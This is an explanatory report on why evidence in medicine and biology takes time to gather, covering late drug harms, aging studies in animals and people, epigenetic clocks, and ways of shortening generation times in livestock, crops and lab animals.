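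The FDA first approved Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease and the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, in December 2023 for people aged 12 and over. In July 2026 it extended the approval to children as young as two (FDA, 2026). The supporting trials included 11 children with sickle cell disease and 15 with thalassaemia, all at least five years old. HealthDay's *FDA Expands Use of First Sickle Cell Disease Gene Therapy for Children* (2026) reports that the FDA extrapolated from these children to younger ones.

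A trial of 26 children has about a one in four chance of missing a side effect that affects 1 in 20 patients. The experience of older patients helps, but Casgevy's two and a half years on the market could not reveal a harm that takes six years to appear. Waiting longer also has a downside, because the disease damages children's organs and the FDA cites evidence that earlier treatment reduces lasting damage. Casgevy's late risks may also be quite different from Skysona's, because Casgevy edits a chosen site with CRISPR instead of inserting a gene with a virus.

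Being able to stop a treatment also reduces the risk of starting it early. People can stop taking a pill, and doctors can filter natalizumab out of the blood within days, but they cannot remove an edited gene from millions of blood cells. But stopping helps only if the damage stops too. About a fifth of the people who developed PML on natalizumab died, and some daughters of women who took DES developed cancer about two decades after their exposure ended.

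### Deadly diseases and healthy users

Suppose a disease kills half of patients within two years, and a new drug reduces that to a quarter. The drug also causes a fatal cancer in 5% of survivors after year three. If 1,000 people fall ill each year, delaying release for five years to measure the cancer risk would lead to 1,250 more deaths from the disease. Releasing the drug immediately would cause about 190 cancer deaths among the people treated in those five years, so early release is better even though the late harm is common.

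CAR-T therapy is a real case with a similar balance. EIN Presswire's *Immunotherapy Shows Long-Term Promise in Aggressive Lymphoma* reports that an estimated 38% of 257 patients whose earlier treatments had failed were alive five years after treatment, and that most of the deaths came within two years. BioSpace's *J&J, Legend tout long-term survival benefits for Carvykti in multiple myeloma* reports that 10 of 20 patients were alive without progression after about five years. Carvykti has a boxed warning about second blood cancers, but if the FDA had required five-year data before approving it, many patients would have died before they could benefit. Neither trial compared these patients with a control group, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

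A deadly disease also makes late harms harder to measure. Only about 98 of the 257 lymphoma patients would still be alive at five years. If none of them then developed a particular late harm, the risk could still be 3%.

The case for early release depends on the alternatives as well as on how deadly the disease is. Untreated cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy is usually fatal, but a stem cell transplant from a well-matched donor can also stop it. Skysona's 15% cancer rate is a strong reason to choose the transplant for a boy who has such a donor, though Skysona may still be the best option for a boy who doesn't. The benefit of a drug with accelerated approval may also be unconfirmed, so patients can face a late harm without having gained anything.

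Prevention is different because most users would have stayed well without the drug. Suppose healthy people have a 1% risk of a heart attack over five years and a drug halves it. Among 1,000 users, it prevents five heart attacks. An equally serious harm that affects 1 user in 200 would cancel that benefit. To be confident that the harm is no more than a tenth as common as the benefit, a company would have to follow 6,000 users for five years and find no cases of the harm, whereas the ICH minimum is 100 users for one year.

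Waiting also does less harm in this example. A one-year delay for 1,000 people would mean about one extra heart attack, compared with hundreds of extra deaths in the deadly disease. If millions of people would take the drug, a delay would lead to more heart attacks, but a late-emerging harm could also injure more people. This is partly why some people expect safety data to become the main bottleneck as drug design improves, especially for drugs that healthy people would take for decades to slow aging.

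## Lifespan studies and biomarkers of aging

A drug that slows aging should help people live longer, but a healthy 40-year-old can expect to live about another 40 years. No sponsor can wait that long for a result. Researchers therefore test most of these drugs in shorter-lived animals and look for measurements that could substitute for lifespan.

### From worms to people

The table shows roughly how long it takes to follow a group of animals until nearly all of them have died. The mouse lifespans are medians for untreated males and females in *Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone* (Strong, Nelson and colleagues, 2025). The monkey lifespan is the median in captivity, from *Caloric restriction improves health and survival of rhesus monkeys* (Mattison, Colman and colleagues, 2017).

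| Animal | Typical lifespan | Length of a study from birth | Some differences from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2 to 3 weeks | 1 to 2 months | No heart, and adult body cells do not divide |
| Fruit fly | About 2 months | 3 to 4 months | No antibodies and few dividing cells |
| Turquoise killifish | 4 to 6 months | Under a year | Adapted to ponds that dry up every year |
| Mouse | 2.2 to 2.4 years | 3 to 4 years | Usually dies of cancer |
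| Dog | 10 to 13 years | More than 15 years | Rarely has heart attacks |
| Rhesus monkey | About 26 years | 30 to 40 years | Lives in a cage on a controlled diet |
| Human | About 80 years | About a century | |

A laboratory can test hundreds of substances in worms in a year, but it cannot use worms to test whether a drug prevents heart attacks, because worms have no heart. Dichloroacetate, which changes how cells produce energy, extended life in worms and flies, but Strong and colleagues found no significant effect in mice. Results can differ even within one species. *Translatability of life‐extending pharmacological treatments between different species* describes one study in which the drug rapamycin lengthened worms' lives by 9% and another in which it raised their maximum lifespan by 29%.

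Killifish have a backbone, a heart and a brain, so they share more diseases with people than worms do, but researchers have tested far fewer drugs in killifish than in worms. Mice are even more similar to people, but most laboratory mice die of cancer, so a drug that only suppresses tumours may extend their lives without slowing aging in general.

### The Interventions Testing Program

Since 2004 the US National Institute on Aging has run the Interventions Testing Program (ITP), which tests drugs that outside scientists propose. Laboratories in Maine, Michigan and Texas run each experiment at the same time. They use mice from a cross of four inbred strains, so every mouse is genetically different and the results do not depend on the peculiarities of one strain.

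Running the experiment at three sites at once replicates it without adding calendar time. It can also prevent mistakes that come from relying on a single site. When the ITP first tested 17-α-estradiol, a weak form of oestrogen, median lifespan in males rose by 28% in Texas but by only 3% at the other two sites. The ITP then tested a higher dose, which extended males' lives significantly at all three.

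The most recent published cohort was born in 2021. Treatment began at seven months of age, and it took almost three years from birth for 90% of the untreated mice to die. The results appeared in September 2025.

Rapamycin, an immunosuppressant given to transplant patients, is the ITP's best-known success. According to *Effect of rapamycin on aging and age-related diseases*, the ITP began its study in 2006 and reported in 2009 that the drug extended life in both sexes, even though some mice first received it at about 20 months old. *Nutrient-Response Pathways in Healthspan and Lifespan Regulation* gives the increase in maximum lifespan as 9% in males and 14% in females. At least twelve other research groups have since tested rapamycin in mice, and *Bench to bedside* describes it as the most reproducible drug of its kind.

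Metformin, a common diabetes drug, did worse. *Longer lifespan in male mice treated with a weakly estrogenic agonist* (Strong, Miller and colleagues, 2016) reports a median lifespan of 835 days in treated males and 780 in untreated ones. This 7% difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35), and there was no difference in females. The ITP tested metformin alone at only one dose, so another dose might work, but testing one would take about four more years.

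Of the first 60 substances the ITP tested, 14 extended life in at least one sex, as did three of the six in the 2021 cohort. If no drug worked, testing 60 substances in two sexes would still produce about three apparent successes by chance, so most of the 14 are probably real. The ITP retested six of the 14, and five worked again. The exception was aspirin, which it retested only at higher doses. Eight of the 14 worked only in males, so it is hard to know which people they might help.

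### Two monkey studies that disagreed

Eating less extends life in many species, including most strains of laboratory mice and rats. In 1987 the National Institute on Aging (NIA) began testing calorie restriction in rhesus monkeys, and the University of Wisconsin started a similar study in 1989. The restricted monkeys were meant to eat about 30% less than the others.

By July 2015, after more than 25 years, the death rate in Wisconsin's calorie-restricted monkeys was 0.54 times the rate in its controls (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.89). The NIA study found no significant difference in survival. In both studies, age-related conditions such as diabetes, cancer and arthritis appeared at least twice as fast in the control animals.

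Mattison and colleagues, who include researchers from both teams, offer several explanations for the disagreement over survival.

- Wisconsin let its control monkeys eat nearly as much as they wanted during the day, whereas the NIA gave its controls fixed portions. The older NIA controls ate about as little as Wisconsin's restricted animals, so restricting food further may have brought no additional benefit.
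- Sugar made up 45% of the carbohydrate in Wisconsin's diet and less than 7% in the NIA's. Wisconsin's restricted monkeys may have lived longer partly because they ate less of an unhealthy diet.
- All the Wisconsin monkeys were adults when restriction began. Some NIA monkeys were only a year old, and restriction may be harmful at that age.
- Endometriosis, a disease of the womb lining, killed 12 of 44 females in the NIA's younger groups and 2 of 30 in Wisconsin. The NIA did not treat chronic conditions until 2010.

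The difference in portions seems especially important because Wisconsin compared a moderate diet with a generous one, while the NIA compared a small diet with a moderate one. The older NIA males support this explanation. Six of the original 20 lived past 40, the previous record for the species, and their group included both restricted and control animals. But the monkeys also differed in ancestry and were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

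Small sample sizes may also explain some of the disagreement. By Schoenfeld's formula, a study needs about 81 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 0.54, and the Wisconsin study had only 76 monkeys. A study that small is likely to exaggerate any effect it detects, so the true benefit was probably less than a 46% reduction in the death rate. Researchers would need a larger third study to separate the effects of sugar, portion size and starting age, and it would last into the 2050s.

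### The Gompertz law and starting late

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that the risk of death rises exponentially with age. If *m*(*x*) is the yearly death rate at age *x*, then

m(x) = m₀ × e^(bx)

where *m₀* sets the overall level of risk and *b* sets how fast it rises. The risk doubles every (ln 2)/*b* years, which is about eight years in adults. The law fits badly in childhood and perhaps at very old ages, but it works well in between. In the ITP's 2021 cohort, half the untreated males had died by 794 days and 90% by 1,069, which implies that their risk doubled about every five months.

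Because the risk rises so steeply, researchers can save a lot of time by enrolling old people. Suppose 70-year-olds have a 2% chance of dying each year and a drug has a hazard ratio of 0.8. The trial needs 630 deaths, the same number as for any other event at that ratio. The average death rate across the two groups is 1.8%, so the trial needs 630/0.018, or 35,000 person-years. The table repeats the calculation for other ages, using the death rate at the start of the trial.

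| Age at enrolment | Yearly death rate | Person-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.15% | 470,000 |
| 60 | 0.84% | 83,000 |
| 70 | 2% | 35,000 |
| 80 | 4.8% | 15,000 |

A sponsor could follow 7,000 people aged 70 for five years. The trial would have enough deaths after about 4.3 years, because the participants' risk of death would rise during the trial. With 3,500 people, getting enough deaths would take about 7.7 years.

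These figures assume that the drug cuts the death rate by a fifth immediately. By the Gompertz law, that would give a 70-year-old the death rate of someone about two and a half years younger. But a drug that slows aging might instead reduce *b*, the speed at which risk rises. If it slowed the rise by 10% from age 70, the hazard ratio after *t* years would be

HR(t) = e^(−0.1bt)

The ratio would start at 1, fall only to 0.96 after five years, and take about 26 years to reach 0.8. Even if it were 0.96 throughout, a trial would need about 19,000 deaths to detect the effect. A drug could therefore slow aging by a worthwhile amount and still look useless in a five-year trial.

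A trial in 70-year-olds can show whether a drug helps people who are already old, but not whether taking it from age 40 would help more. If the drug fails, treatment may have started too late. Encouragingly, *Longevity, aging and rapamycin* reports that rapamycin's effect in mice was similar whether treatment began at 270 or 600 days of age. Calorie restriction, by contrast, works better in rodents when it begins early.

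The time saved depends on whether old subjects are already available. A laboratory that breeds its own mice has to wait 20 months for them to reach 20 months of age, but a human trial can recruit from the millions of people who are already 70.

### How epigenetic clocks work

An epigenetic clock estimates a person's age, or how fast they are aging, from chemical tags called methyl groups on their DNA. The tags help control which genes are active, and their pattern changes with age. Researchers usually take a blood sample and measure, at hundreds of thousands of sites, what share of the DNA copies carry a tag. A clock is a weighted sum of some of those shares:

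Clock value = w₀ + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

Here *m₁* is the share with a tag at the first site and *w₁* is its weight. A computer searches for the weights that best predict a known quantity in a large group of people, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty sets most weights to zero and reduces the risk of fitting chance patterns. The clock's meaning depends on which quantity researchers trained it to predict.

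The first aging clocks predicted how many years people had lived, and they are very accurate. But a perfect one would be useless in a drug trial because it would give the same value to everyone born on the same day, so only a clock's prediction errors could contain information about health.

Later clocks, such as PhenoAge and GrimAge, predict the risk of death. To build PhenoAge, researchers combined age and nine blood measurements into a score that predicted mortality among 9,926 Americans over 23 years. They then trained the clock to predict that score from DNA. DunedinPACE predicts the speed of aging. Its data come from 817 New Zealanders born in 1972 and 1973. Researchers measured their fitness, kidney function, gum health and other traits four times between the ages of 26 and 45. A value of 1 means one year of biological aging per calendar year.

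These clocks can produce a result in one day because researchers had already waited two decades for the training data. But they were trained on differences between people, and a drug may change the DNA tags they measure without changing what made some of those people healthier. GrimAge, for example, uses tags that reflect how much a person has smoked. A drug that erased those tags without repairing the lungs would lower a smoker's estimated age but not the risk of lung disease. A drug can also change the mix of immune cells in the blood. Different types of cells carry different tags, so the clock value could change even if no cell had become younger.

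### What CALERIE found

CALERIE was the first randomised trial of long-term calorie restriction in people who were not obese. It assigned 145 healthy adults to eat 25% less for two years and 75 to eat as usual. Their average age was 38. The diet group actually ate about 12% less.

In *Effect of long-term caloric restriction on DNA methylation measures of biological aging*, Waziry, Ryan and colleagues (2023) applied several clocks to stored blood from 197 of the participants. The table gives the difference between the groups after two years, in standard deviations, with negative numbers favouring the diet.

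| Clock | What it predicts | Effect of the diet (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| PhenoAge | Risk of death | 0.05 (−0.11 to 0.20) |
| GrimAge | Risk of death | 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) |
| DunedinPACE | Speed of aging | −0.25 (−0.41 to −0.09) |

The DunedinPACE result corresponds to aging 2 to 3% more slowly. *Quantification of the pace of biological aging in humans* reports a far larger effect using an older measure, based on ordinary clinical tests instead of DNA. Biological age by this measure rose by 0.71 years per year in the control group and 0.11 in the diet group. The same diet therefore slowed aging by about 85%, by 2 to 3%, or not at all, depending on the measure.

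Waziry and colleagues suggest that DunedinPACE may be more sensitive to a two-year change because it measures the current pace of aging, whereas the other two clocks estimate damage built up over a lifetime. That is reasonable, but DunedinPACE may have partly detected weight loss. The traits used to build it include body mass index, waist-to-hip ratio, cholesterol and leptin, a hormone that fat cells produce, and dieting changes all of these directly. Losing weight might itself help people live longer, but it is not the same as slower aging throughout the body.

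The paper estimates from observational studies that a 2 to 3% slower pace of aging corresponds to as much as 10 to 15% fewer deaths. This assumes that someone whose clock slows on a diet gains the same advantage as someone whose clock was always slow, which has to be shown before the clock can serve as a surrogate. Following the CALERIE participants for the rest of their lives would not show this, because detecting a 15% reduction would take about 1,200 deaths and only 220 people took part.

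### Newer tests of the clocks

In 2025 researchers in Scotland published a comparison of how well 14 clocks predicted 174 diseases in nearly 19,000 people. Clocks trained on death or the speed of aging did much better than those trained on calendar age. This is good evidence that clock values are associated with later health, but the study did not test whether changing a person's clock value affects disease.

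The European DO-HEALTH trial comes closer to answering that question. It gave people aged 70 and over omega-3 supplements, vitamin D, an exercise programme or combinations of these for three years. A 2025 analysis of 777 participants found that omega-3 slowed PhenoAge, DunedinPACE and a newer version of GrimAge by the equivalent of about three to four months over the three years. Yet the full trial of more than 2,000 people had found no significant benefit on its main outcomes, which included blood pressure, memory, fractures and infections. Fish oil, a common source of omega-3, also did not extend lifespan in the ITP's mice.

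The readings of all three clocks can therefore change in a trial whose main clinical results are negative. This does not prove that the clocks were wrong, because a three-month difference in biological age might be too small to affect fractures in three years. Later analyses of DO-HEALTH also found fewer cancers in people who received all three treatments.

### Metformin and other human trials

The proposed TAME trial (Targeting Aging with Metformin) would give metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 without diabetes, at 14 US centres over six years. Its main outcome combines death with the first appearance of several age-related diseases, including heart disease, cancer and dementia, and does not rely on aging clocks.

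Counting diseases makes the trial much shorter. If 5% of the control group has one of these events each year and metformin has a hazard ratio of 0.8, 3,000 people would provide 630 events in about five years. If the trial counted only deaths, initially 2% a year, it would take almost nine years. The combined outcome could also show that one drug delays several diseases, which would be better evidence of slower aging than a reduction in one of them. However, most of the effect might come from a single common disease, so researchers would have to examine each component of the outcome separately.

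TAME's organisers discussed the design with the FDA in 2015, and officials were open to it. By 2025 the organisers had still not raised enough money to begin. Metformin is a cheap generic drug, so no company stands to earn much from a new use. The evidence for metformin has also weakened. A British study in 2014 found that people with diabetes who took metformin lived slightly longer than people without diabetes, but a Danish study in 2022 did not find this advantage. Aging-US's *Metformin Emerges as a Promising Candidate* (2026) reports that, according to a review published in August, identifying the right outcome measures and the people who would benefit is still a challenge.

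TPR's *San Antonio's Barshop Institute to test three approved drugs for slowing aging* (2026) describes another human trial, VITAL-H, which will compare rapamycin, the weight-loss drug semaglutide, the diabetes drug dapagliflozin and a placebo in 726 people in their 60s. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is providing up to $38 million. The trial will last three years and measure biological markers and "intrinsic capacity", a World Health Organization framework that covers movement, thinking, the senses and vitality.

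VITAL-H cannot show whether the drugs extend life. With about 180 people in each group and a death rate of around 1% a year, only five or six people per group would die during the trial. But keeping people mobile and mentally sharp is valuable in itself, so intrinsic capacity is more than a substitute for measuring survival. The programme that funds the trial also aims to find early markers of aging.

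The ITP published its rapamycin result in 2009, and researchers were still preparing VITAL-H in March 2026. Little of that 17-year gap was spent waiting for biological processes. *A Grand Challenge in Aging Interventions* argues that aging researchers never properly followed up the mouse results in people, and proposes a human version of the ITP.

The FDA has not approved any drug to extend healthy life in people, as Transposon Therapeutics (2026) noted when it won funding from the same programme to test an antiviral-type drug. The agency has also not accepted an epigenetic clock as a surrogate endpoint, and its furthest progress on aging has been in dogs.

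### Dogs

Pet dogs share their owners' homes, get many of the same diseases as people and reach old age in about a decade. The company Loyal is testing LOY-002, a daily pill meant to improve metabolism in dogs that are at least ten years old and weigh at least 14 pounds. Its STAY trial compares the pill with a placebo in 1,300 dogs at 70 clinics and follows each dog for up to four years. Enrolment finished in July 2025, so the last dogs could remain in the trial until mid-2029.

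That should be long enough to detect a substantial effect. If dogs of this age die at a rate of about 20% a year, 1,300 of them would take less than four years to reach the 630 deaths needed to detect a hazard ratio of 0.8. The same number of 70-year-old people would take more than 16 years.

Loyal may be able to sell the pill before the trial ends. The FDA can grant conditional approval to an animal drug that is safe and has a "reasonable expectation of effectiveness". The company then has up to five years to gather the remaining evidence. Loyal (2026) announced in January that the FDA had accepted its safety data, after accepting its effectiveness data in February 2025. ConsumerAffairs' *A pill to help dogs live longer moves closer to FDA approval* reports that the manufacturing review is unfinished.

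This is the clearest regulatory progress on lifespan so far, because the FDA has accepted longer healthy life as a benefit a drugmaker can claim. But the effectiveness data do not show that treated dogs live longer. Loyal says the effectiveness package for an earlier drug drew on published research, observational studies and shorter experiments. As with accelerated approval for people, the wait for the real outcome now comes after the drug goes on sale.

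The Dog Aging Project is testing rapamycin in its TRIAD trial, which plans to enrol 580 middle-aged dogs, treat them for a year and follow them for two more. Success in dogs would strengthen the case for a large human trial, but it could not show the right human dose or the risks to people of taking an immune-suppressing drug for decades.

### What would validate an aging surrogate?

An aging clock could replace survival as a trial endpoint only if, across many randomised trials, treatments that slowed the clock more also extended life more. Researchers do not yet have a drug that has slowed aging in people and reduced their deaths. They could, however, begin testing this relationship in trials that have already finished.

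Some large trials of statins, blood pressure drugs and other treatments stored blood from before and during treatment, and their organisers know who later died. Laboratories could run aging clocks on those samples within a few years. Most of the delay would be institutional, as it was when researchers collected old fracture trials to validate bone density. However, these drugs mainly prevent heart attacks and strokes, so a clock that predicted their benefits might still fail for a drug that works on cancer or the immune system.

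Researchers could also test clocks early in mice. They could measure the clocks in middle-aged mice taking drugs the ITP has already tested, without knowing which drug each mouse received, and see whether the clock readings identify the drugs that extend life. A clock that failed this test would be unlikely to work in people, and one that passed would still need human evidence.

New trials would take longer. If sponsors started ten at once, each testing a different drug in 7,000 people aged 70, they would need 70,000 people and about eight years, allowing two years for enrolment, a little over four for enough deaths to occur, and one or two for set-up and analysis. Follow-up would have to be much longer if the drugs slowed aging gradually instead of cutting the death rate immediately. Several of the drugs would also have to work, because ten failures could show that a clock predicts benefits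 that don't occur, but not that it detects real ones.

Even then, the clock would be validated only for people who start treatment around age 70. Someone who wants to take a drug from age 40 needs to know whether an early change in the clock predicts better health three or four decades later. Researchers could follow younger people until they develop disease rather than until they die, but that would still take decades unless the drug had a very large effect.

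## Generation times and growth cycles

Aging researchers have to wait for animals to grow old. Breeders and geneticists only need animals or plants to mature and reproduce, but often over many successive generations. The table gives typical times under good conditions.

| Organism | Time for one generation | Generations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium | 20 minutes | 26,000 |
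| Baker's yeast | 90 minutes | 5,800 |
| Tuberculosis bacterium | About 20 hours | 440 |
| Human cell line such as HeLa | About 1 day | 365 |
| Fruit fly | About 10 days | 36 |
| *Arabidopsis*, a small weed used in genetics | 6 to 8 weeks | 6 to 8 |
| Mouse | About 10 weeks | 5 |
| Spring wheat in an ordinary glasshouse | 4 to 6 months | 2 to 3 |
| Cattle | About 2 years at the fastest | 0.5 |
| Many forest trees | 10 to 30 years | 0.1 or fewer |

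For single cells, one generation is one doubling. A cell needs 30 doublings to become a billion cells, which takes *E. coli* 10 hours, the tuberculosis bacterium 25 days and a human cell line a month. These rates hold only while the cells have enough food.

### Breeding a mouse with three altered genes

Suppose a researcher wants mice in which both copies of three different genes are disabled. A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, and the pups can breed about seven weeks after birth, so each generation takes about ten weeks.

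*CRISPR/Cas9‐mediated genome editing* describes the older way to make such animals. Researchers altered a gene in embryonic stem cells, injected the cells into an early mouse embryo and checked whether the resulting mouse passed the change to its offspring. Since 2013 they have also been able to inject the gene-editing tool CRISPR directly into fertilised eggs and alter several genes at once. The table compares possible schedules for three genes on different chromosomes.

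| Pups born in week | Stem-cell method | Direct embryo editing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Mice with one altered gene in some of their cells | Mice with all three genes altered |
| 13 | Carriers of one altered gene | Carriers of all three |
| 23 | Carriers of two | Both copies of all three genes altered |
| 33 | Carriers of all three | |
| 43 | Both copies of all three genes altered | |

Editing the embryo removes two generations, or 20 weeks. In both schedules, only 1 in 64 pups from the last mating inherits altered copies of all three genes from both parents, so the researcher needs about 190 pups for a 95% chance of getting one. With fewer cages, the researcher could breed for two of the genes first and the third afterwards, but this would add 10 weeks.

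Sometimes the edited mice born in week 3 are already good enough. *Resources for the design of CRISPR gene editing experiments* reports that up to 35 to 40% of mice can have both copies of a single targeted gene disrupted. If the three genes were disrupted independently, at best about 1 mouse in 16 would have all three fully disrupted. However, the edited mice are often mosaics, with different changes in different cells, because editing can continue after the egg starts to divide. Breeding them for another generation or two gives a more uniform line. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *Heritable Multiplex Genetic Engineering in Rats Using CRISPR/Cas9*, disrupted four genes in rats in one step and rarely detected mosaicism.

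Embryo editing saves even more time when the genes are close together on one chromosome. Mice usually inherit such genes as a block, so crossing three separate lines might never bring the altered versions together. *CRISPR-Mediated Triple Knockout of SLAMF1, SLAMF5 and SLAMF6 Supports Positive Signaling Roles* describes the use of CRISPR to disable three neighbouring immune genes in one mouse.

The saving is also larger in animals that mature slowly. Macaques take about four years to mature, so a breeding schedule with five successive births would last about 18 years. In *One-step generation of complete gene knockout mice and monkeys*, Zuo, Cai and colleagues (2017) used several guide molecules to disable genes completely in a single generation. But editing does not shorten pregnancy or growth, so researchers still have to wait for the edited monkeys to reach the age they want to study.

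### The breeder's equation

Breeders usually want to improve traits that depend on many genes, such as milk yield. They choose the best animals or plants as parents and repeat the process in the next generation. The breeder's equation gives the expected improvement per year:

R = i × r × σ / L

- R is the yearly gain in average genetic merit.
- i is the selection intensity, which measures how far the chosen parents stand above the average candidate, in standard deviations.
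- r is the accuracy, the correlation between estimated and true genetic merit.
- σ is the standard deviation of genetic merit among the candidates.
- L is the generation interval, the average age of parents when the offspring that replace them are born, in years.

Suppose σ is 300 kg of milk a year and breeders can either wait for accurate records or choose parents earlier with less information.

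| Strategy | i | r | L | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for records, choose the top 10% | 1.76 | 0.90 | 6 | 79 kg |
| Choose early with the same accuracy | 1.76 | 0.90 | 3 | 158 kg |
| Choose early with lower accuracy | 1.76 | 0.75 | 3 | 132 kg |
| Choose early with lower accuracy, from the top 4% | 2.15 | 0.75 | 3 | 161 kg |

Halving the generation interval doubles the rate of genetic gain if nothing else changes. If selection accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the rate still rises by two-thirds, and breeders can restore the full doubling by testing more candidates and selecting a smaller share of them. The benefit disappears only if accuracy falls to 0.45.

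### Choosing dairy bulls by their DNA

A bull produces no milk, so breeders used to judge him by his daughters' milk records. *Generation intervals in the age of genomics*, in Hoard's Dairyman, adds up the time this took. The bull needed about a year to mature, and his daughters were born about a year later. They took two years to grow up and have a calf, and recording their milk took most of another year. The bull was five years old by then, and about six when his sons were born.

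Genomic selection lets breeders estimate a bull's merit from his DNA before he is mature. The US system uses 78,964 DNA markers (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022, *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*). Researchers estimate the effect of each marker from animals that already have reliable records, then add up the effects of the markers a calf carries. Like an epigenetic clock, this estimate is a weighted sum that depends on years of earlier observations.

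The US released its first official genomic evaluations in January 2009. *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals* (García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues, 2016) reports that the fathers of Holstein bulls had been about seven years old when their sons were born and the mothers about four, and that both ages fell to about two and a half. Wiggans and Carrillo report that net merit, an estimate of an animal's genetic value for lifetime profit, rose among marketed Holstein bulls by $40 a year between 2005 and 2009 and by $85 a year from 2011.

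Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019) made the same comparison for three French breeds in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*. The table shows the measured rise in yearly gain next to the rise that the shorter interval alone would produce.

| Bulls | Average age of parents before | After | Rise expected from the interval alone | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
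| US Holstein | 5.5 years | 2.5 years | 120% | 113% |
| French Holstein | 4.9 years | 2.5 years | 100% | 33% |
| Montbéliarde | 5.8 years | 3.4 years | 70% | 50% |
| Normande | 5.8 years | 3.1 years | 90% | 71% |

The US figures fit the equation well, but the yearly gain had already risen from $13 to $40 before genomic selection began, so some of the later increase might have happened without it. In French Holsteins, the gain per generation fell by about a third, which cancelled much of the benefit of the shorter interval. Doublet and colleagues suggest that breeds may differ because they have different breeding goals and scoring formulas. Timing may also explain part of the shortfall, because the "after" intervals are for bulls born in 2015, when intervals were still falling, while the gains cover bulls born from 2012 to 2015.

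Faster breeding can also reduce genetic variation, which means a smaller σ and slower progress later. In French Holsteins, the yearly rise in inbreeding, calculated from pedigrees, increased from 0.09 to 0.49 percentage points. The rate per generation reached about 1.4%, above the 1% that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization considers acceptable. In the other two breeds, the researchers found no significant change in the yearly rate of inbreeding measured from DNA, so shorter generations need not cause this problem.

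Dairy breeders have little left to gain from using younger parents. In *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*, Cole considers generation intervals close to their biological minimum and unlikely to fall further without advanced laboratory methods. One such method would produce eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, letting breeders go through several generations without raising a cow. But each generation shuffles the DNA and weakens the link between the genetic markers and the genes they track, so breeders would still need new milk records to keep the predictions accurate.

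Dairy breeding is one of the clearest cases in which prediction has replaced a long wait. Breeders had decades of records to train their model, and they can check its predictions a few years later, when the bulls' daughters produce milk. Researchers who want to use aging clocks instead of measuring survival don't have a similarly steady supply of results.

### Six generations of wheat in a year

Plant breeders can shorten a crop's generation time by speed breeding, in which they grow plants under lights for about 22 hours a day and harvest the seed early. The plants flower in about half the usual time, according to Plantae's *Speed breeding is a powerful tool to accelerate crop research and breeding*. Watson and Ghosh (2017) report up to six generations a year for spring wheat, barley, chickpea and pea, and four for canola, compared with two to three in a normal glasshouse.

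Soybean needs short days to flower, whereas wheat does well under long days. *Rapid generation advancement in soybean* describes a method that gives soybean 22-hour days only after it has flowered. The method reportedly produces six generations a year, compared with one to three using standard methods. Breeders can also shorten generation time by changing the plant itself. A fast-cycling barley line completes a generation in 63 days, compared with 84 for the variety Golden Promise.

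Breeders need these generations because the offspring of a cross are not uniform. A first-generation plant carries two different versions of every gene at which its parents differed. Each round of self-pollination halves the share of those genes that are still mixed, so it falls to 12.5% in the fourth generation and below 1% in the eighth. Only a nearly uniform line will produce plants that look and yield the same when farmers sow its seed.

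Growing six generations a year gets new varieties to farmers less than six times as fast if only some of the generations in a breeding programme are sped up. *Simulations of rate of genetic gain in dry bean breeding programs* assumes that eight generations normally take eight years. Speed breeding fits the first four into one year, but the other four still take a year each, so the total falls to five years. That is 1.6 times faster, which matches Amdahl's law when half the work goes four times faster. Even if the first four generations took no time at all, the programme would last four years. *ADAM-Plant*, a plant breeding simulator, includes an example with the same schedule for crops such as wheat. Both schedules are plausible plans rather than measurements of time saved.

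### Why field trials take several seasons

Breeders still have to grow the new lines in fields to see how they yield and how they cope with disease and bad weather. One line may do better than another in a wet year and worse in a dry one. If breeders test two lines for *y* years in *f* places, the variance of their estimated difference is roughly

V₁/y + V₂/f + V₃/(y × f)

V₁ measures how much the difference changes from year to year across all the places, V₂ how much it changes from place to place, and V₃ the remaining variation. Adding fields reduces the second and third terms but not the first. If the difference varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.3 tonnes per hectare, a one-year trial will have at least that much uncertainty even with a thousand fields. After three years, this part of the uncertainty falls to 0.17 tonnes per hectare.

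With more money, breeders can test lines in somewhat more varied weather. They can plant in distant regions, where the same year may be wet in one place and dry in another, or use fields in the other hemisphere to get two seasons a year. They can also create a drought by keeping rain off a plot. These methods work best when breeders already know which conditions matter.

### Human neurons keep their own time

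Some cells take a long time to mature after they stop dividing. Researchers can make human neurons from stem cells within weeks, but the neurons need months to develop adult-like activity. *Old enough to be a model*, a 2026 review, explains that cultured neurons tend to resemble those of a fetus, which is a problem for studying psychiatric disorders that appear later in life.

The slow development of human neurons comes largely from the cells themselves. *Neurogenesis in primates versus rodents and the value of non-human primate models* reports that human neurons develop from stem cells two to three times more slowly than mouse neurons, and that they still mature slowly when transplanted into a mouse brain. It also reports that human cells take longer to divide and that their proteins last about twice as long as those of mouse cells.

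This pace can be changed somewhat. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, are less active in human neurons than in mouse neurons. In 2023 researchers in Belgium increased mitochondrial activity in human neurons, and the cells matured weeks early. Reducing it in mouse neurons slowed their maturation. Since the change worked in both directions, metabolism probably helps set the pace rather than merely reflecting it. Saving weeks is useful, but human neurons normally take many months to mature.

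Another approach targets epigenetic marks, chemical tags similar to those used in aging clocks. In *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation*, Ciceri, Baggiolini and colleagues (2024) briefly blocked enzymes that maintain some of these marks in the cells that give rise to neurons, and the resulting neurons matured faster. The same laboratory later combined two drugs that act on such marks with two compounds that trigger calcium signals, as normal brain activity does. *Combined small-molecule treatment accelerates maturation of human pluripotent stem cell-derived neurons* reports improvements in the neurons' connections, electrical activity and gene expression. Because these are separate measures, they are hard to convert into a number of months saved.

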